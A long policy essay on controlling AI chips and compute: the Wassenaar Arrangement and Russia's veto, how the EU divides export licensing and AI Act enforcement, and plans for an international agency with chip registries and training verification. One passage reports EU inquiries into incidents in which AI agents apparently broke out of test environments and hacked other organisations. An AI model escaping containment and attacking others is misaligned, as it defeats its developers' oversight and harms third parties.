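CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. The Arrangement's *About Us* page describes a small secretariat in Vienna and a decision-making meeting normally held once a year. Members promise to control everything on two lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use items, and can change either list only by consensus.

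Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Under the founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), members tell each other which dual-use licences they have refused for exports to non-members. They report refusals for sensitive items individually within 60 days, and the rest in a summary twice a year. The document contains no penalty for a member that ignores the lists. Members can still veto what goes on the lists, but they no longer have the veto over one another's sales that existed under CoCom.

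The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership is a poor match for the chip supply chain. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany belong, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, does not. Taiwan therefore has no veto over the group's chip controls, although every member does, including Malta. China is also outside and would need the consent of all 42 members to join. A diplomatic source quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) said "there could be different views" on an application.

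None of the five countries that Washington singled out in its November rule on chip exports (Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil) is a member, and neither is the United Arab Emirates. Some non-members follow the lists anyway. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls.

### Russia's veto

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says that Russia has reportedly used its veto to block controls on emerging technologies. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

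The regime hasn't stopped working altogether. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the chair of its December 2025 meeting reported that members had "updated and improved" the lists. Both accounts could be true if the changes mostly revised existing entries. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell who blocked what.

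The other members cannot expel Russia, since the rules contain no procedure for it and any decision would need Russia's vote. Russia has also obstructed new members, according to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Like-minded Wassenaar members have responded by adopting similar controls under their own laws. During 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others added controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them an incentive by letting American companies export certain technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 countries that had introduced or announced such controls, though not every country qualified for every technology.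 The European Union has since added chips and chipmaking tools to its list, based on commitments its members made outside the Wassenaar consensus (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026).

This approach gets around Russia's veto and lets each country keep its own licensing system. But the United States decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, and can return to unilateral rules if it isn't satisfied. Suri (2026) points out in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that the MATCH Act would do this for chipmaking tools, breaking with Wassenaar's voluntary approach.

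Removing Russia wouldn't have produced a consensus on chips for China. Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state, and CSIS reports that European governments are wary of controls that explicitly target China. Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of the controls, and a better voting rule can't resolve that.

### When one member refuses and another sells

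The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, also works by consensus and leaves licensing to its members. Its guidelines for dual-use goods include a "no-undercut" practice. If one member has refused an export, another should not approve an essentially identical one without first consulting the member that refused.

Suppose the Netherlands refuses to let ASML sell a lithography machine to a Chinese factory, and the factory then orders an equivalent machine from Nikon in Japan. Under CoCom's procedure for sensitive goods, Japan would have needed every member's consent. Under the nuclear suppliers' practice, Japan would consult the Dutch before deciding. Under Wassenaar, Japan could approve the sale and would have to notify the other members only if the machine were on the list of sensitive items, in which case it would have 60 days to do so.

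Consultation lets the Dutch share intelligence about the factory before the machine leaves Japan, and makes it harder for Japan to claim that it didn't know about the refusal. Japan could still export the machine, so consultation is much weaker than a veto, but governments may accept it more readily for that reason.

A no-undercut rule has two gaps that matter for chips. It applies only after a state has refused a licence, so it would not have stopped Toshiba, which got its licence with a false description. It also does not stop a buyer who gets chips legally from diverting them.

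### What difference does membership make?

It is hard to measure how much a regime changes its members' behaviour. Comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the effect, because Wassenaar expects applicants to have effective controls before they join. CoCom's secrecy also makes it hard to study, since a researcher would need to know which items it had listed and which exceptions it had granted.

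The field evidence suggests that membership alone does little to guarantee enforcement. The National Academies panel visited European and Asian countries and found that members interpreted the same list differently and devoted very different resources to enforcing it. The Norwegian police investigation found suspected breaches in several member states over a decade. Japan was a CoCom member both when it approved the export of Toshiba's machines and when it tightened its law, so membership can't explain the change.

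Common lists seem to influence countries outside a regime, as Taiwan and Singapore show. Copying a technical list takes a small government much less work than writing one. But copying the list doesn't give the government inspectors or a reason to use them.

### A smaller group of chip suppliers

One proposal would leave Wassenaar in place and create a smaller group for advanced technology. CSIS reports that experts have suggested "mini-regimes" modeled on the G7 that would include countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands. For chips, the natural members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany.

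Six governments could agree much faster than the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which can take up to three years to add a technology to its list. That is about long enough for a new generation of AI chips to replace the one under discussion. If each government independently had a 98% chance of accepting a new control, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 43% with 42 governments and 89% with six. A small group could also share intelligence more freely and review one another's licensing records. Such reviews might have exposed the shortage of officials in Tokyo and Oslo.

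Taiwan's membership would cause diplomatic trouble because most countries don't recognise it as a state. But a regime doesn't have to be based on a treaty between states, and Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". European governments might be more reluctant to join a group that China would see as a coalition against it.

The more serious objection is that the group would leave out the countries through which smugglers move chips. Even if its members agreed on a perfect list, they could lose track of chips in Malaysia. But if the countries that host the data centres became full members, one that profits from Chinese customers could veto controls on those customers.

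CoCom dealt with a similar problem by making agreements with non-members. By the time it closed, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were cooperating with it. Members could also ask an importing country's government to certify that the goods had arrived and would not be re-exported without permission. A chip-supplier group could ask Malaysia for the same certificates, along with regular inspections, and offer faster licences in return. The 1987 panel recommended such inducements, although it found that the agreements reached by then fell well short of what the US government wanted.

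Such a bargain seems more promising than leaving the host states out or giving them a veto. A bargain over AI chips might be easier to reach than one over CoCom goods was, because Singapore and Malaysia depend on foreign suppliers for the chips they want. But an arrival certificate shows only that the chips are in the country, not who is renting them. Host governments would also still have to enforce a list they had no part in writing.

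The United States might also be reluctant to accept the group's rules. Under a no-undercut practice, if another member had refused to sell China a chip like the H200, Washington would have had to consult that member before approving its own sales. Under CoCom, the United States made most of the requests for exceptions, and its allies often suspected it of trying to enter the market first, though the National Academies panel found no evidence of that. The allies would have more reason for suspicion today, because the US government has agreed to take a 25% fee on H200 sales to China.

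## How does the European Union divide enforcement between Brussels and national governments?

The 27 members of the European Union share one export control list, which is legally binding, unlike Wassenaar's lists. The European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels, updates the list. National authorities do almost everything else, from deciding licences to prosecuting smugglers. The EU chose nearly the opposite arrangement for the most powerful AI models. Since August 2026, the Commission itself has policed the companies that develop them.

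### A furnace for Libya

In 1991 a German company, Fritz Werner, applied to export an industrial furnace to Libya, where it had earlier installed a repair shop with a foundry. Germany required licences for such furnaces to keep them out of Libya's missile programme. It refused Werner a licence, and the company sued. A Frankfurt court suspected that officials cared more about Germany's reputation than its safety, and asked the European Court of Justice whether European law allowed a country to block exports for that reason.

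In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that a rule restricting exports is trade policy, whatever its motive. Trade policy belonged exclusively to the European Community, the EU's forerunner. Member states could therefore restrict exports only with the Community's authorisation, even when they cited security.

But the Community had already given that authorisation in a 1969 regulation, which let states limit exports for reasons of public security. The Court read "security" to include the effects of a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations, so European law didn't stop Germany from refusing the licence on that ground.

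On the same day, the Court applied this reasoning in *Leifer*, a criminal case against three men accused of sending equipment and chemicals to Iraq without licences. It added that a state may punish exporters who ignore its licensing rules if the penalties are proportionate.

The EU has the legal power over dual-use exports but still lets member states exercise most of it. The common system that began in 1995 put licensing procedures in a trade regulation but kept the lists of goods and destinations in a separate foreign-policy decision that only the governments could change, according to Schmitt's *A Common European Export Policy for Defence and Dual-Use Items?* (2001). A new regulation in 2000 brought the lists under trade law, which lets a qualified majority of governments change them. Schmitt thought member states might eventually lose their exclusive authority over licences as a result,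 but they still have it a quarter of a century later.

### Who does what

The current law, Regulation 2021/821, gives the Commission a large part in only one of the five enforcement tasks, writing the list. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, objects within two months. Either can extend that deadline by two months. The Commission issued seven of these acts between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six updated the list, and one removed Russia from the EU's standing export permits. In July 2026 the Commission asked to keep the power for another five years.

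The Commission can change the EU's control list only to reflect commitments that the member states have already accepted, usually in a regime such as Wassenaar, so it can't add a chip solely because its own engineers consider it dangerous.

The authority in the exporter's country issues licences, which are valid throughout the EU. Since 2000, an authority that wants to approve a sale has had to consult any member state that refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years. This rule made the Nuclear Suppliers Group's no-undercut practice binding law. The authority can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other states.

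National governments also detect and punish violations. The Commission runs an electronic system for sharing information on licences and has set up a group to support national enforcement agencies, but it has no export inspectors or prosecutors. Each state sets its own penalties, which the regulation requires to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

Disputes start in national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice what the law means. In a case now before the Court, an Austrian company wants to send training aircraft to Myanmar. Austria first allowed the exports, then refused to extend permission because of the Myanmar air force's human rights record. The company argues that its planes are civilian and therefore not dual-use items. Legal 500's *How A Trouser Button Becomes A Dual-use Item Before The CJEU* (2026) reports that the Advocate General, who advises the judges, has proposed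 an extremely broad definition of dual-use items. If the judges adopt it, governments will probably be able to restrict a lot of ordinary computer hardware as well.

They would do so under three articles that deal with goods missing from the EU list:

- Article 4 lets an authority tell an exporter that it needs a licence because the buyer may want the item for weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, for military use.
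- Article 9, which the Dutch used to restrict ASML's machines, lets a state adopt a list of its own.
- Article 10 lets other states apply that list to their own exporters.

The Commission's July 2026 compilation contains lists from three countries (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list focuses on chipmaking equipment, Spain's includes some chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, and Finland's covers the processors used for AI.

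### AI chips on the European list

Until 2025 the EU's control list mostly repeated what the international regimes had agreed, so Russia's obstruction at Wassenaar also held up European controls. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments outside the Wassenaar consensus, and the Commission wrote these into a new "500 series" of EU-only entries, which let it get around the obstruction without a new law. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) took effect that November and applies directly in every member state, so even Cyprus, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar, has to license the new items.

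The 2025 entries cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. Nvidia's H100 is far above that, at about 15,800. Its older A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The European control therefore did not cover the A100, although the United States had restricted it since 2022.

An update in force since 20 November 2026 closes that gap. According to National Law Review (2026), it adds chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if their designers meant them for data centres and their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its circuitry made with advanced transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is

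4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04.

The A100 now needs a licence. The density test covers small, efficient chips that each stay below the main limit but that a buyer can combine in large numbers. The American rule also uses the figures 1,600 and 5.92, but its main limit is lower, at 4,800.

The European list still doesn't cover some useful chips. Nvidia slowed down its H20 for the Chinese market, leaving it with a TPP of 2,368 on a chip of 814 square millimetres. The resulting density of 2.9 is too low for the list, although the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

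The update also covers more of the chipmaking process, including tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium in extremely thin layers, some equipment used alongside EUV machines, and two kinds of wafer-cleaning machine. The EU's Russia sanctions refer to the same list, so the ban on dual-use exports to Russia also covers all the new items.

Few AI chips are made in Europe, and American law already covered most of the AI chips there. The EU entries still matter because a Czech prosecutor can't charge someone with breaking American export rules. A dealer in Prague who sends H100s to China without a licence now breaks a law that Czech customs officers and courts enforce.

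The control came late, though, about three years after the American one. Even after the member states made their commitments, the 2025 update took almost six months to come into force, and the 2026 update took seven.

### One list, many enforcers

Exporters' duties vary between member states despite the common list. Under Article 4, an exporter must alert officials if it knows that an unlisted item is meant for a forbidden use. A member state can also require a licence whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 16 states have done so, one of them only partly, and 11 have not. For example, a Danish company that suspects its components will end up in a foreign missile must apply for a licence, but a German company with the same suspicion doesn't have to unless it knows or officials have warned it.

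The 11 states with the weaker rule include Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, and therefore many of the EU's largest exporters. One state, Belgium, has only partly adopted the stricter rule. Flanders and Wallonia both have it, because Belgium's regional governments regulate these exports, so part of European export control is handled below the national level.

A member state can be stricter than others on one rule and laxer on another. Fifteen states have extended their controls on brokers, who arrange sales between other countries, to at least some unlisted goods or additional uses. The Netherlands is one of them but lacks the rule on suspicion, while Denmark has that rule but not the wider controls on brokers. Having a rule also does not show how hard a country looks for people who break it.

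In a 2024 white paper, the European Commission warned that national controls were creating a patchwork. A national list applies only to goods leaving the EU, while goods move freely between member states. A Spanish company that can't export a machine could sell it to a customer in a member state without the same control, and the customer could then legally export it. A government can require a permit for the first sale if the seller knows the machine will leave the EU, but an intermediate buyer can easily hide that.

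Article 10 should reduce the problem by letting other states copy the Spanish control. But most states planned to apply one another's lists by privately notifying individual companies, which doesn't cover exporters officials don't know about. Some states have no legal basis for adopting national lists. The state that wrote the original control doesn't find out whether others have approved exports of the same item.

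The Commission stood to gain power from the changes it wanted, and its example of a Spanish exporter is hypothetical, but the mechanism is still plausible. It now matters less for AI chips, because the most powerful ones are on the EU's common list, and more for chipmaking tools that only the Dutch or Spanish lists cover.

The evidence on punishment is older. Wetter's *Enforcing European Union Law on Exports of Dual-use Goods* (2009), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that EU states had prosecuted few illegal exporters and generally punished them lightly. In one landmark case, Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had supplied the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A.Q. Khan, was sentenced to only 18 months, even after an appeal court lengthened his sentence. Wetter wanted member states to coordinate their penalties.

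A 2024 EU directive requires the 26 member states other than Denmark to set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years for serious breaches of EU sanctions. It doesn't cover ordinary export control offences. A smuggler who sends AI chips to Russia therefore faces roughly comparable penalties in those 26 countries, while the penalties for sending them to China still depend on national law.

Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3% of the EU's total goods exports, and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the value.

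Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reports 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Most needed little judgement, as 89,388 of them came under the EU's general permits for low-risk exports. Another 18,549 were individual licences, about 38 for every refusal. That ratio doesn't prove that officials were lenient, because companies seldom apply for licences they don't expect to get. The EU-wide totals also don't show whether one national authority approves sales that another would refuse.

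The Commission is now studying that question. In June 2026 it opened an evaluation of the whole regulation. The consultation, which closed on 15 October, asked among other things how uniformly national authorities apply the rules, according to Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen utvärderar reglerna om produkter med dubbla användningsområden* (2026). In its white paper, the Commission had called the matter urgent and promised to start the evaluation by early 2025.

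### The Commission as an AI regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, unlike the thresholds in the American state laws. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. This flexibility became more valuable after Anthropic disclosed that some of its record-setting models had needed less computing power than outsiders believed.

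The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

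A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

National authorities still enforce much of the Act. They supervise most AI products, as opposed to the underlying models, although the Commission also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model. The rules for high-risk products won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

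The European Commission has started cautiously. It says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) that it prefers to settle questions through informal "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it sent questions about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models, and a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

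In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly this month. The Commission says it has so far only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

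Some lawyers argue that the Act would not apply in such a case, because it covers only models already on the market and these incidents happened during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. If the companies challenge that reading, the EU's courts will have to decide how early in a model's life the Commission can intervene.

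Four months is too short to judge the Commission's record, but it already faces staffing and political problems that have also troubled the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine could affect trade negotiations. The Commission also handles those negotiations and may be tempted to treat a developer leniently to get a better deal.

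### Why governments kept export licences

| Task | Dual-use exports | Largest AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the rules cover | Commission, following member states' commitments | Threshold in the AI Act, which the Commission can amend |
| Giving permission | National or regional authorities | No licence; developers notify the Commission |
| Detecting breaches | National customs, police and intelligence services | Commission |
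| Punishing them | National authorities and courts | Commission |
| Settling disputes | National courts, with the Court of Justice on EU law | EU courts |

Practical and political reasons explain this arrangement better than the EU's legal powers, which would suggest the reverse. Since *Werner*, the EU has had exclusive power over dual-use exports, while it shares power with the member states over the internal market, the main legal basis for the AI Act. But exclusive power determines who may make the rules, and a legislature can leave someone else to enforce them.

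Export licensing relies on institutions that governments already had. National officials had been deciding licences since CoCom, with help from their own intelligence services, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. When governments negotiated the AI Act, they had no established regulators of general-purpose models to protect, so they could let the Commission regulate those models.

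The number of companies also matters. A few developers, most of them American, offer the same models in all 27 countries, so national regulators would test the same model 27 times. There are far more exporters, and a local official is more likely to know whether a small engineering company and its foreign customer are genuine.

Governments also had less to lose from strict AI rules than from strict export controls. A Dutch company loses a sale when the Netherlands refuses an export licence, whereas most European governments have no company at risk when the Commission investigates OpenAI. France and Germany, which did have promising AI developers, joined Italy in late 2023 in arguing for self-regulation of general-purpose models. This suggests that states will resist central control most strongly where it affects an important national industry. If so, the Netherlands would be the strongest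 opponent of central control over chipmaking tools.

### The case for a European licensing office

Central licensing would end forum shopping, because every exporter would apply to the same office under the same policy. It could also protect member states with important technology, which the European Commission argues face pressure from allies to restrict exports and threats of retaliation from the countries targeted. Holland High Tech (2025), a Dutch technology partnership, gives ASML as the example. If the Commission decided ASML's licences, the United States would have to address demands like those in the MATCH Act to a body representing the whole European market, and China would have less reason to single out the Netherlands.

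The EU already bears some of the consequences of national decisions. If China challenged a Dutch control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it, even though the Netherlands can adopt such a control without consulting the Commission. It therefore seems fair for the EU to have some say in those decisions.

Critics can reply that the Commission isn't equipped for the job. In 2001 Schmitt noted that it lacked the technical competence to assess the security risks of dual-use technology, and that some experts feared trade would come before security. The Commission has since gained experience, especially from the sanctions on Russia. But it still has no intelligence service, and a government might hesitate to send it a sensitive file that officials from 26 other countries could see.

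A single office would also concentrate political pressure, and its mistakes would apply across the EU. Today, a company that wants to sell a borderline product needs to persuade only one government, but a bad decision by that government doesn't bind the others. If the Commission traded away a chip control for better terms on cars, no member state could keep the control on its own unless the new law allowed it.

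The most serious objection to central licensing is that it would fail to prevent many violations. Toshiba got its licence by lying to officials, and diverters typically act after the goods have shipped. An office in Brussels could be deceived as easily as one in The Hague, and it would still need national police to investigate and national courts to imprison offenders. Common penalties and a stricter duty to report suspicious orders would probably do more than central licensing to stop chip smuggling, and governments could adopt both while keeping control of their licences.

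Central licensing makes more sense for a few products such as EUV machines. The number of applications would be small, each decision would matter to the whole EU, and the country that makes the product faces foreign pressure alone. But Dutch officials know ASML's machines and customers better than anyone in Brussels, and the Netherlands would give up control of its most valuable technology company's exports. The Commission's white paper proposed a common list, a forum where senior officials could agree on positions, and earlier warning of new national controls, but not central licensing.

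## Could an international body enforce limits on chips and compute?

An international agency could probably count AI chips and inspect large data centres, if governments let its inspectors in. Punishing a government that broke the rules would be much harder, especially the American or Chinese government. Researchers have published fairly detailed plans for such an agency, and most of these plans borrow from the control of nuclear material.

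### Three plans

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most gradual plan. National regulators would decide whether a company may carry out a very large training run. An International AI Agency would write common safety standards, check that members followed them and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

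*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop all training above a limit, and suggests starting at 10^25 operations. An international body would set the limits and keep a worldwide register of chips. National agencies would license exports and fine offenders. Countries would also agree on quotas for how many AI chips their factories could make, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs.

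*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest plan, which starts with an agreement between the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The plan would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval for anything above 10^22. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The plan would also outlaw some AI research, because better algorithms could make the limits ineffective. The 10^24 limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computing to train.

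| Task | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The agency writes standards; national laws apply them | An international body | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China |
| Giving permission | National regulators | National agencies, within international limits | Coalition authorities |
| Detecting breaches | National regulators and the agency's auditors | International and national inspectors | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
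| Punishing them | Supplier states withhold chips | National fines and seizures; joint sanctions | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |

National governments would impose most of the penalties under all three plans. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would give an agency somewhat more power, because the agency's limits on computing would be legally binding in member countries. But it would first have to negotiate those limits with their governments.

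### What the nuclear agency can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and 191 states have joined it. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, and inspectors visit only the sites those countries offer.

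Inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check a country's records. If the records don't match what they find, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help and recommend suspending the country's membership rights. Suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member has a seat. The agency can't impose fines or trade sanctions. The Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Individual governments can also impose their own.

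No country has a veto on the Board. In 2005 it found Iran in breach by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. In North Korea's case, detection worked better than punishment. Inspectors noticed in the early 1990s that the country's declarations didn't match their samples, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2024 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

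The agency also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. It learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated wider inspection powers, which many countries have accepted. An AI agency could face the same problem, because an accurate count of the chips in declared data centres would not reveal chips held elsewhere.

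### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield proposes a similar bargain, in which countries that accept safeguards could keep buying advanced chips. Malaysia, for example, can't make its own, so it would have a strong reason to accept. Chip suppliers would have more leverage than nuclear suppliers do. The dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stopped complying would soon fall behind.

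Other features of chips make them harder to control than uranium. There are more than 20 million advanced AI chips, mostly in private hands, and they give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI model, so even outdated chips may need monitoring. A thief can also make copies of a trained model, which is impossible with plutonium.

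The biggest difference from the nuclear treaty, which mainly binds countries that don't have the weapons, is that an AI treaty would have to bind the countries that lead the field, the United States and China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because the two countries are rivals, China is angry about export controls and Western countries fear espionage. Such an agency could make it harder for other countries to train dangerous models. It could let China buy better chips in exchange for accepting safeguards, but it couldn't limit what Chinese companies did with the chips they already had.

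Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. Their plan therefore starts with an agreement between the two countries, like the Cold War agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles, and then tries to bring in everyone else.

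An agency could also inspect governments instead of data centres. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reviews national laws and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. A similar body for chips could check whether Malaysian customs officers trace missing servers and whether cloud companies know who their customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments could set up such a body without a formal treaty. It would need far fewer inspectors and could work well against smuggling. It would be little use against a government running its own secret project, since the regulators under review would work for that government.

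### How inspectors would check

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agency would have to follow new chips into monitored sites, make sure nobody misuses the chips there, and find any existing chips that owners have hidden.

**Chip registries.** Each chip would get a permanent identity at the factory, and every seller would report its sales. Belfield suggests starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose 1% of the chips in a data centre are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that they notice at least one missing is

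1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would depend on each chip's key staying secret, since anyone who got the key could answer from somewhere else. If the US defence bill passes with its tracking requirement for exported chips, American law may bring this technology into use before any treaty does.

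**On-chip metering.** A counter on each chip would record how many operations the chip had performed. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. A more secure design would seal the chip in a case with a second processor that monitored everything going in and out. Nobody has yet shown a working version that could withstand tampering by a hostile government.

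Under a proof-of-training scheme, a developer would save copies of its model at intervals, with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would pick one interval, repeat the training and check that it produced the next copy. The inspector could then compare the computing in the developer's records with the total its chips could have done. If the chips had enough unexplained time to train a forbidden model, the developer would have to account for it.

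That last step requires very complete records. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days, and a 10^24 training run would take

10^24 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours.

That is only 3% of the total, so the developer would have to explain more than 97% of its chips' time. With a 10^25 limit, it would have to explain about 71%.

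Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add interviews and whistleblower protection, neither of which needs new technology. They also see a serious obstacle to repeating a rival's calculations, because both sides would need a computing site they trusted not to leak the results.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research. One rated "requires R&D" looks technically plausible but has no working prototype.

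| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Takes many people and can't provide continuous monitoring |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for a rough check | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Depends on honest reports and regular audits |
| Location checks | Near-term using software | Someone could tamper with the chip |
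| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Developers could split work between chips |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Doesn't yet work at the scale of the largest models |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Governments may refuse to let others control their chips |
| Joint approval of each training run | Speculative | Nobody has worked out who would hold the keys |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. On-chip metering could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If development began when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, metering would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari estimates that chip production will have spread too widely to impose such features by about 2032 (pessimistic) or 2036 (optimistic). These dates are very uncertain, but they leave little time to spare.

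However, Ansari considers physical inspection a core part of any treaty and rates it as ready now. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to buildings can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could live near a data centre, count its chips and put cameras inside. They could also make the operator divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The operator could still use the chips to answer users' questions but would struggle to train a large model across the groups.

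Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that slow connections will work for long, because recent training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth older ones needed. An early treaty would therefore rely heavily on people inside data centres. This is technically possible, but governments would have to accept the kind of inspection they like least.

### How small could a secret project be?

Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as training limits fall, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Suppose a government wants to train a model secretly in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, using H100s at 40% of their peak speed. To reach 10^26 operations, it needs

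10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, each chip uses about one kilowatt.

| Training total | H100s needed for 100 days | Power use | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | Sales records or an informant |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | Electricity records; satellites may miss it |
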